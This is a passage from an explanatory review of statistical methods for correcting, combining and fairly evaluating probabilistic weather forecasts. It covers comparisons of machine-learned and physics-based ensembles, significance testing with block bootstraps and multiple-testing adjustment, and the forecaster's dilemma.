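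Recalibration cannot recover information that averaging has diluted. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three forecasters who shared one piece of information and each had another piece that the others lacked. The best of the three had a logarithmic score of 1.99 (lower is better), compared with 1.92 for the linear pool and 1.89 for the beta-transformed pool. A regression on the three forecast means would have an expected score of about 1.78, and a forecaster with all the information would have 1.42.

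*Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) makes the transformation more flexible by replacing the single beta distribution with a mixture of several. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the mixture performed substantially better than the linear pool. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) applies the beta-transformed pool to pairs of EMOS forecasts and fits it by minimizing the CRPS. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that forecasters still use the beta-transformed pool less than the linear pool.

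### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Bayesian predictive synthesis treats the forecasts themselves as data. A decision maker receives densities h₁, ..., h_J from J forecasters or models and updates their own beliefs about y. A full Bayesian analysis would need a probability model for whole density functions, which is hard to specify. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, build on earlier theory showing that a certain class of such models always leads to the form

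p(y | h₁, ..., h_J) = ∫ α(y | x₁, ..., x_J) h₁(x₁) ⋯ h_J(x_J) dx₁ ⋯ dx_J

To simulate from this, one draws a value xⱼ from each forecast and then draws y from α. The synthesis function α describes what the decision maker would believe about y if each forecaster had named the single value xⱼ with certainty. It can correct a forecaster's bias and allow for forecasters who tend to make the same mistakes. *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2017) explains that α accounts for the dependence among forecasters, so the product of densities does not mean that the decision maker regards them as independent.

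If α picks one of the xⱼ with fixed probabilities, the result is a linear pool. Letting those probabilities depend on the values drawn allows one model to count for more in frost and another in heat. The main version uses a regression with intercept θ₀, weights θⱼ and residual variance v. If forecast j has mean mⱼ and variance Hⱼ, the combined forecast has

mean = θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼmⱼ

variance = v + Σⱼ θⱼ²Hⱼ

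In the example with A and B, weights of ½ and a residual variance of ½ give a calibrated forecast with mean (A + B)/2 and variance 1.5. But this version cannot reach the ideal forecast N(A + B, 1). Weights of 1 would give a variance of at least 4, because the formula treats each forecaster's variance of 2 as noise. The largest equal weights that keep the forecast calibrated are 0.58, which give a variance of 1.35. The regression on forecast means avoids this problem by estimating the error variance directly.

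The advantage of synthesis is that it can adapt when a forecaster becomes biased or starts to resemble another. McAlinn and West do this by letting the weights drift from one period to the next, and they report more accurate forecasts of quarterly US inflation. But the theory does not determine α, so a weather service would still have to choose its form and estimate its parameters from an archive. Researchers are still extending the method, for example in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026).

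### The benefit of correction from 2002 to 2014

Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues (2014), in *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts*, tested whether correction becomes less useful as raw ensembles improve. They used ECMWF forecasts of temperature, wind speed and daily precipitation from January 2002 to March 2014. They fitted EMOS separately for each variable at stations around the world and tracked how the difference in skill between the raw and corrected forecasts changed.

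The difference stayed almost constant over the 12 years, probably in part because much of the progress in a forecasting model, such as better starting conditions, improves the raw and corrected forecasts alike. A station in a valley will also continue to differ from the average of its grid cell. These results describe a physics-based model several generations old, and machine-learned ensembles may have different errors.

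### Physics-based and machine-learned wind forecasts

Kocsis and Baran made the first comparison of ECMWF's two ensembles after correction. Their wind study, described earlier, used 50 members from each system and lead times of 1 to 15 days. They trained the corrections for each lead time on the latest 60 days. They fitted EMOS separately for each station, but for quantile regression they pooled stations into 100 groups with similar winds and forecast errors. The test covered 79 days, from 13 September to 30 November 2025.

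The raw physics-based ensemble was better than the machine-learned one at every lead time. The machine-learned ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse, and the mean absolute error of its median was about 3% worse. Both ensembles were strongly underdispersed, the machine-learned one more so. Both had a worse CRPS than a climatology made from the station's latest 50 observations.

After correction, forecasts from both systems were significantly better than climatology up to day 11, and the difference between the two systems nearly disappeared. With EMOS, the physics-based system was significantly better only on days 1 to 4 and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12, the machine-learned system scored slightly better, but not significantly so. Quantile regression gave a similar pattern, with a slightly larger advantage for the physics-based system. Much of the raw difference therefore came from errors that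 correction could remove. Kocsis and Baran suggest that resolution explains part of the difference, since the machine-learned model's grid was more than three times as coarse.

The choice of correction depended on the purpose. EMOS had a significantly better CRPS only in the first few days, while quantile regression had better coverage at all lead times and better forecasts of the 5th percentile.

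The ranking of the raw ensembles may not hold elsewhere. The developers of the machine-learned ensemble found that it predicted wind better than the physics-based one in the tropics and the northern extratropics, using forecasts from February to September 2024 and a different set of stations. The comparison by Kocsis and Baran covers a single autumn and predates the May 2026 upgrades of both systems.

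### Adding a machine-learned ensemble to a blend

Forecasters can combine machine-learned and physics-based ensembles. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) combined ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble with MOGREPS-UK, the UK Met Office's physics-based regional ensemble. They tested temperature forecasts at British stations from November 2024 to January 2025. Their blend was a linear pool that gave 80% of the weight to the system with the better CRPS at each lead time and 20% to the other.

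MOGREPS-UK was better than the machine-learned ensemble on days 1 to 4 and worse on day 5. The blend was better than both on all five days. Its Brier scores also had better resolution than those of either system.

To explain the gain, they divided the blend's score into two parts:

CRPS of blend = Σᵢ wᵢ CRPSᵢ − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ = ∫ (Fᵢ(t) − Fⱼ(t))² dt measures how much two forecast distributions differ. In the example with A and B, each forecaster's CRPS is 0.80 and C is 0.36, so the equal blend scores 0.80 − 0.36/4 = 0.71. A blend can never score worse than the weighted average of its components, but it can score worse than the best one if the others are poor.

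At two days ahead, the second term was about 12% of the blend's CRPS for MOGREPS-UK with the machine-learned ensemble, 11% for MOGREPS-UK with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and 9% for the two ECMWF ensembles together. The ECMWF systems probably resemble each other because the machine-learned one was trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, which ECMWF produced with its physics-based model. MOGREPS-UK gained almost as much from the physics-based ensemble as from the machine-learned one, so the gain came from combining models with different errors rather than from machine learning itself. A blend of all three was best from day 2 to day 5.

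Two features of the test favour the blend. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used the test period itself to choose which system got 80% of the weight, though such a coarse choice probably had little effect. They also did not adjust for ensemble size, and MOGREPS-UK had only 18 members. Even if all the members had come from the same calibrated normal distribution, adding 50 members with a total weight of 20% to those 18 would have lowered the CRPS by about 2%.

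### Calibrating before and after blending

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues then tested correction and blending together, giving equal weight to the machine-learned ensemble and MOGREPS-G, the Met Office's global ensemble. They fitted EMOS to each system with data from October 2024. This improved both systems by similar amounts, and a blend of the corrected forecasts was better than a blend of the raw ones. Applying EMOS again to the blend improved it further, especially at short lead times. This second improvement is expected from the theory of linear pools, because averaging two calibrated forecasts makes them too wide. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they plot the gains without giving percentages and used only one month of training data.

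Their findings agree with those of Trotta and colleagues (2025), who added ECMWF's single machine-learned forecast to a blend. A single forecast gives no probabilities, so Trotta and colleagues derived them from the distance between the forecast and a threshold. A forecast just below 25 °C, for example, would count as a moderate chance of exceeding 25 °C. They then corrected these probabilities to bring them closer to observed frequencies without changing the resolution. According to Sop Nkuiate and colleagues, the machine-learned forecast improved the blend even where it was less accurate than the physics-based model, and calibration helped both before and after blending.

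An ensemble is a more natural source of probabilities than a single forecast, but comparing the two studies does not show how much using one helps, because they used different blends and weights. Trotta and colleagues optimized the weights for each lead time, while the British study fixed them at 80% and 20%.

### Gains at stations and gains on a grid

All these results compare forecasts with station observations. Many machine-learned models are instead scored against gridded analyses or reanalyses, often the same kind of data they trained on. *Grid‐ Versus Station‐Based Postprocessing of Ensemble Temperature Forecasts* compared both approaches on ECMWF temperature forecasts. Correction helped in both cases, from one day to more than two weeks ahead, but more at stations. This is expected because a gridded analysis leaves out most of the difference between a grid cell and a station.

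The correction in *Xaurora* (2026), by Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, is an example of a gain measured on a grid. Xaurora turns Aurora, a neural network that makes a single global forecast, into a model that produces ensembles. Its ten-member ensembles were underdispersed, particularly at short lead times. The correction has four steps:

1. Subtract the ensemble mean from each member.
2. Divide the remaining pattern into components of different sizes, from thousands of kilometres down to the grid scale.
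3. Multiply each component by a factor for its size and another for the lead time.
4. Add the components back to the ensemble mean.

The factor for each size comes from the earlier relationship between spread and error. For M members, it is the square root of

M/(M + 1) × (squared error of the ensemble mean)/(ensemble variance)

If the squared error at some scale is 4.4 times the variance of ten members, the factor is 2. Walt and colleagues fitted the factors to forecasts for 2021 and tested them on 2022, using ERA5 as the truth. The CRPS improved by up to 15%, most of all for temperature two metres above the ground at short lead times. Their scores imply temperature gains of about 10% at three days, 8% at five and 2% at ten. Even after correction, Xaurora's temperature CRPS was 0.5% worse than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at three days and 10% worse at ten, though Walt and colleagues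 scored the ECMWF ensemble against a different analysis.

Some of the improvement may come from the score used. Walt and colleagues used the fair CRPS, which can overstate the gain when a correction stretches members around their mean, as in Roberts's example. With ten members, normally distributed errors and a spread that has to double, a real gain of 8% would look like 11%. The size-adjusted error of the ensemble mean in Walt and colleagues' results also improved, although the correction leaves the mean unchanged.

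The 15% is also not comparable with gains at stations. The correction uses the same factors everywhere, so it cannot remove the bias at a particular valley station. A local forecast would still need a correction such as EMOS, trained on observations from that place.

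## Testing whether a correction is a real improvement

Many of the published gains are only a few percent of the CRPS, and a few unusual weeks can produce a difference that size between two equally good methods. A test should therefore score both methods on the same held-out cases and examine the difference for each day t:

dₜ = old method's score − new method's score

A positive value means the new method did better. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases reflect both a method's skill and how predictable the weather was.

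Pairing also removes noise, because a difficult day is usually difficult for both methods. Suppose each method's daily CRPS has a standard deviation of 1 °C and the two scores have a correlation of 0.875. The daily difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Over 200 independent days, the standard error of the average difference is 0.035 °C, compared with 0.1 °C if each method had been tested on a separate set of 200 days.

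### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, divides the average difference d̄ by its standard error:

t = √n d̄/σ̂, with σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + ...)

Here n is the number of days, γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart. If the methods are equally good and n is large, t is approximately standard normal, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

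The covariances matter because one method may do better throughout a spell of similar weather. Suppose the average gain over 200 days is 0.05 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the days are independent, t is 1.41, and two equally good methods would differ by at least this much 16% of the time. Suppose instead that differences on successive days have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day of separation. The variance σ² is then 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + ...) = 3 times as large, so the 200 days contain only as much information as 67 independent ones. As a result, t falls to 0.82 and the probability rises to 41%.

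Neither value of t is significant. With 500 days, the same average gain would be significant if the days were independent (t = 2.24), but not after correcting for the correlation between days (t = 1.29).

In practice the covariances must be estimated, and the usual shortcuts, two of which are described in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), can leave some out. The first includes covariances only up to k − 1 days apart for a k-day forecast, because the errors of ideal forecasts are uncorrelated at longer gaps. For a one-day forecast this includes none, so t in the 200-day example stays at 1.41. The second gives declining weights to covariances up to about n^(1/4) days apart, which reduces t only to 1.04.

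Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that when score differences are strongly persistent, it can be harder to establish that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a nearly equal competitor. A crude benchmark, such as a constant, can be wrong in the same direction for months, which makes the score differences highly correlated from day to day. If the correlation between successive days were 0.95 in the 200-day example, even an average gain of 0.2 °C would give a t of only 0.91. With even stronger persistence, the test often gives a significant result when there is no real difference. It is therefore worth plotting the daily differences before testing them.

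### Resampling blocks of days

A block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without a formula for the covariances, and it works for skill scores as well as for average differences. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, use this version:

1. Compute both methods' scores for every day, station and lead time.
2. Choose a block length. They suggest three times the whole-number part of n^(1/4), which gives 9 days for a 200-day test and 12 for a year.
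3. Draw blocks of consecutive days at random, allowing repeats, until they fill the original number of days. Keep all the scores from a day together.
4. Compute the skill score from this artificial record.
5. Repeat many times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error.

Blocks preserve most of the correlation between successive days, but lose it where one block ends and the next begins. In the 200-day example, 9-day blocks would make the interval about 8% too narrow. Pohle and colleagues recommend checking whether other block lengths change the conclusion.

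Keeping each day's scores together when resampling preserves the correlation between stations. This matters because, by the earlier formula for totals, 100 stations whose score differences have a correlation of 0.3 with one another provide only about as much information as three independent stations. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts* (2015) resampled single days from a 92-day test, which allows for correlation between stations but assumes that the days are independent. That assumption can fail even for daily averages over many places. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021), the daily score differences between two forecast systems had a correlation of 0.34 from one day to the next, so the study used 27-day blocks. The two systems' scores differed on only 32 of the 731 days, so the test provided much less evidence than 731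 days would suggest.

Resampling days shows how the result might change at the same stations in other weather. A claim about other regions requires resampling places too. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of air pollution forecasts, used whole European countries and US states as blocks. Resampling cannot add weather that the test period lacked. *GenCast* drew 10,000 resamples for its comparison with ECMWF's ensemble, but all came from 2019.

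### Many stations and lead times

Testing each station separately produces false findings. The wind gust comparison described earlier covered 175 stations and 22 lead times, which gives 3,850 tests for each pair of methods. At the 5% level, about 190 of these would be significant by chance if the methods were equally good. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, criticizes the common practice of reporting such results without adjusting for the number of tests. Because neighbouring stations have similar weather, the false findings form patches on a map that look physically meaningful.

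Wilks recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that satisfies

i-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × i/m

That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. Suppose five stations have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three stations pass, although four have p-values below 0.05. According to Wilks, the procedure is only modestly sensitive to correlation between places.

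In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, the two best networks tied on average CRPS. After the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment, the network that output distribution parameters was still significantly better in 47% of the combinations of station and lead time, and the one that output a quantile function in 43%. Networks with the same average CRPS can therefore have real local differences, and a weather service could choose a different network for each station.

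Pohle and colleagues widen the intervals on a graph of skill against lead time so that together they should contain all the true values. With 31 lead times, the simplest version makes each 90% interval about 1.8 times as wide. They applied this approach to European temperature forecasts for 2022 from Pangu-Weather, a neural network that makes single forecasts. Isotonic regression turned these forecasts into distributions, which were significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead and significantly worse beyond about 150 hours. Between those lead times, neither was significantly better.

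### The choice of baseline

That comparison applied a statistical correction to Pangu-Weather but not to the benchmark, ECMWF's operational ensemble. Without the correction, an ensemble made by adding noise to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions was competitive only for the first 24 hours. Some of Pangu-Weather's advantage may therefore come from post-processing, which could have improved the ECMWF ensemble too.

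The apparent size of a gain can vary several-fold depending on the baseline. The table shows how much the best wind gust network, with a CRPS of 0.84 m/s, improves on four baselines from the same study.

| Baseline | CRPS (m/s) | Network's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 1.72 | 51% |
| Raw ensemble | 1.33 | 37% |
| EMOS | 0.95 | 12% |
| EMOS with boosting | 0.88 | 5% |

All four percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The gain over climatology shows whether the forecast is worth having, and the gain over the raw ensemble shows whether correcting it is worthwhile. Neither gain justifies a neural network, because EMOS already provides most of both. A bias-corrected ensemble is a useful baseline between the raw ensemble and EMOS because it shows how much of the gain requires more than subtracting an average error. It does not always outperform the raw ensemble, though,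 as the Washington pressure forecasts showed.

Comparing a method with a strong baseline can also show that extra complexity does not improve the forecasts. In *Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts of temperature in Santiago de Chile* (2018), BMA and two versions of EMOS all improved significantly on the raw ensemble but did not differ significantly from one another. The study recommends using a simpler method and grouping the stations carefully.

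Even a suitable baseline is weak if its training data are poor. A new method trained on nine years of reforecasts should be compared with EMOS fitted to the same nine years, not to the last 30 days.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a damaging storm, people ask who predicted it, but judging forecasts only on such days favours forecasters who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If the chance of a storm is 10%, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score over all days by forecasting 10%. On storm days alone, a forecast probability p scores (p − 1)², so forecasting 100% is always best.

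The same thing happens with any proper score S. Let g be the true density of the observation, and let w(y) be the weight that an evaluator gives to outcome y, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The expected weighted score of a forecast F is

∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy

Up to a constant factor, this is the expected score if the observation had density proportional to w(y)g(y). Because S is proper, the best forecast is the distribution with that density rather than the true distribution. If w keeps only outcomes above a threshold, the best forecast gives no probability to outcomes below it.

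Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation in which the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance ⅔, and μ itself varies with mean 0 and variance ⅓. One forecaster knows μ, another always issues the climatological distribution, and a third, the "extremist", knows μ but adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Distribution issued | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
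|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | N(μ, ⅔) | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | N(0, 1) | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | N(μ + 2.5, ⅔) | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks best on days with extreme outcomes. The effect also appears in real forecasts. When Lerch and colleagues scored four US inflation models only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than inflation in the current quarter.

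As with coverage on extreme days, selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. Another remedy is the threshold-weighted CRPS, used earlier for strong winds. It includes every day, and in its general form each threshold z has a weight w(z):

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The score remains proper because the weights depend on the threshold and not on what happened. The last column of the table counts only thresholds above the 95th percentile, and the extremist ranks last again.

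A threshold-weighted score cannot make up for a lack of events, however. In the table, the perfect forecaster's threshold-weighted score is only about 5% better than the climatological forecaster's, compared with almost 20% for the ordinary CRPS, so telling the two apart takes many more cases. With very few events, the worse forecaster may get the better score. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each day, and one forecaster correctly says 1% while another always says 0%. In 37% of 100-day tests the event never happens, and the forecaster who said 0% scores better.

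Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too light. Weighted scores also gave no consistent advantage over ordinary ones in detecting the better forecast. A claim about extremes should therefore come with the number of separate events in the test, counting a storm that hit 50 stations as one.

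### Value to a particular user

A method can also have a better average score and still be worse for somebody who uses it. The cost–loss model is the source of the decision rule mentioned earlier with the Brier score. Protection costs C and prevents a loss L. If the event has probability p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so the user should act when

p > C/L

ECMWF researchers explored this model in the late 1990s to explain the value of ensembles to people making practical decisions, according to ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*.

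Suppose frost occurs on 24 of 100 nights, and each frost destroys €1,000 of unprotected fruit. Forecast A gives a 0% chance of frost on 40 nights and 40% on the other 60. Forecast B gives 10% on 80 nights and 80% on the other 20. Both are perfectly calibrated, and B has the better Brier score, 0.104 against A's 0.144. The table shows the total expense for two growers who pay different amounts for protection.

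| Cost of protection per night | Using forecast A | Using forecast B | Best fixed policy without a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €3,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 (always protect) |
| €500 | €24,000 | €18,000 | €24,000 (never protect) |

The grower with cheap protection acts whenever the chance of frost exceeds 5%. Forecast B is always above 5%, so it is worth nothing to this grower, while forecast A identifies 40 safe nights. The grower with expensive protection acts only above 50%, so this grower never acts on forecast A, which never reaches that level. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* likewise describes users with a particular cost–loss ratio who could not benefit from a single control forecast, even after it was converted into probabilities.

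*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) therefore recommends Murphy diagrams, which plot the average score at each decision threshold. If one method is better at every threshold, it is the clear choice, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on which thresholds the users have. The cost–loss model is a simplification, since real users may not know their costs or may be unable to afford one large loss.

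### An order of checks

These checks begin with faults that would invalidate everything after them:

1. Look for data leakage, including settings chosen on the test days.
2. Confirm that every method has a score for exactly the same cases.
3. Check bias and coverage by season, station, lead time and forecast spread.
4. Compare a proper score with those of climatology, the raw ensemble and a well-trained EMOS.
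5. Plot the daily score differences, then compute an interval from blocks of days. The plot shows whether a few days produced the whole gain.
6. Adjust any station-by-station tests for their number.
7. For extremes, use a threshold-weighted score and count the independent events.
8. Compare the methods at the probabilities where users would act.
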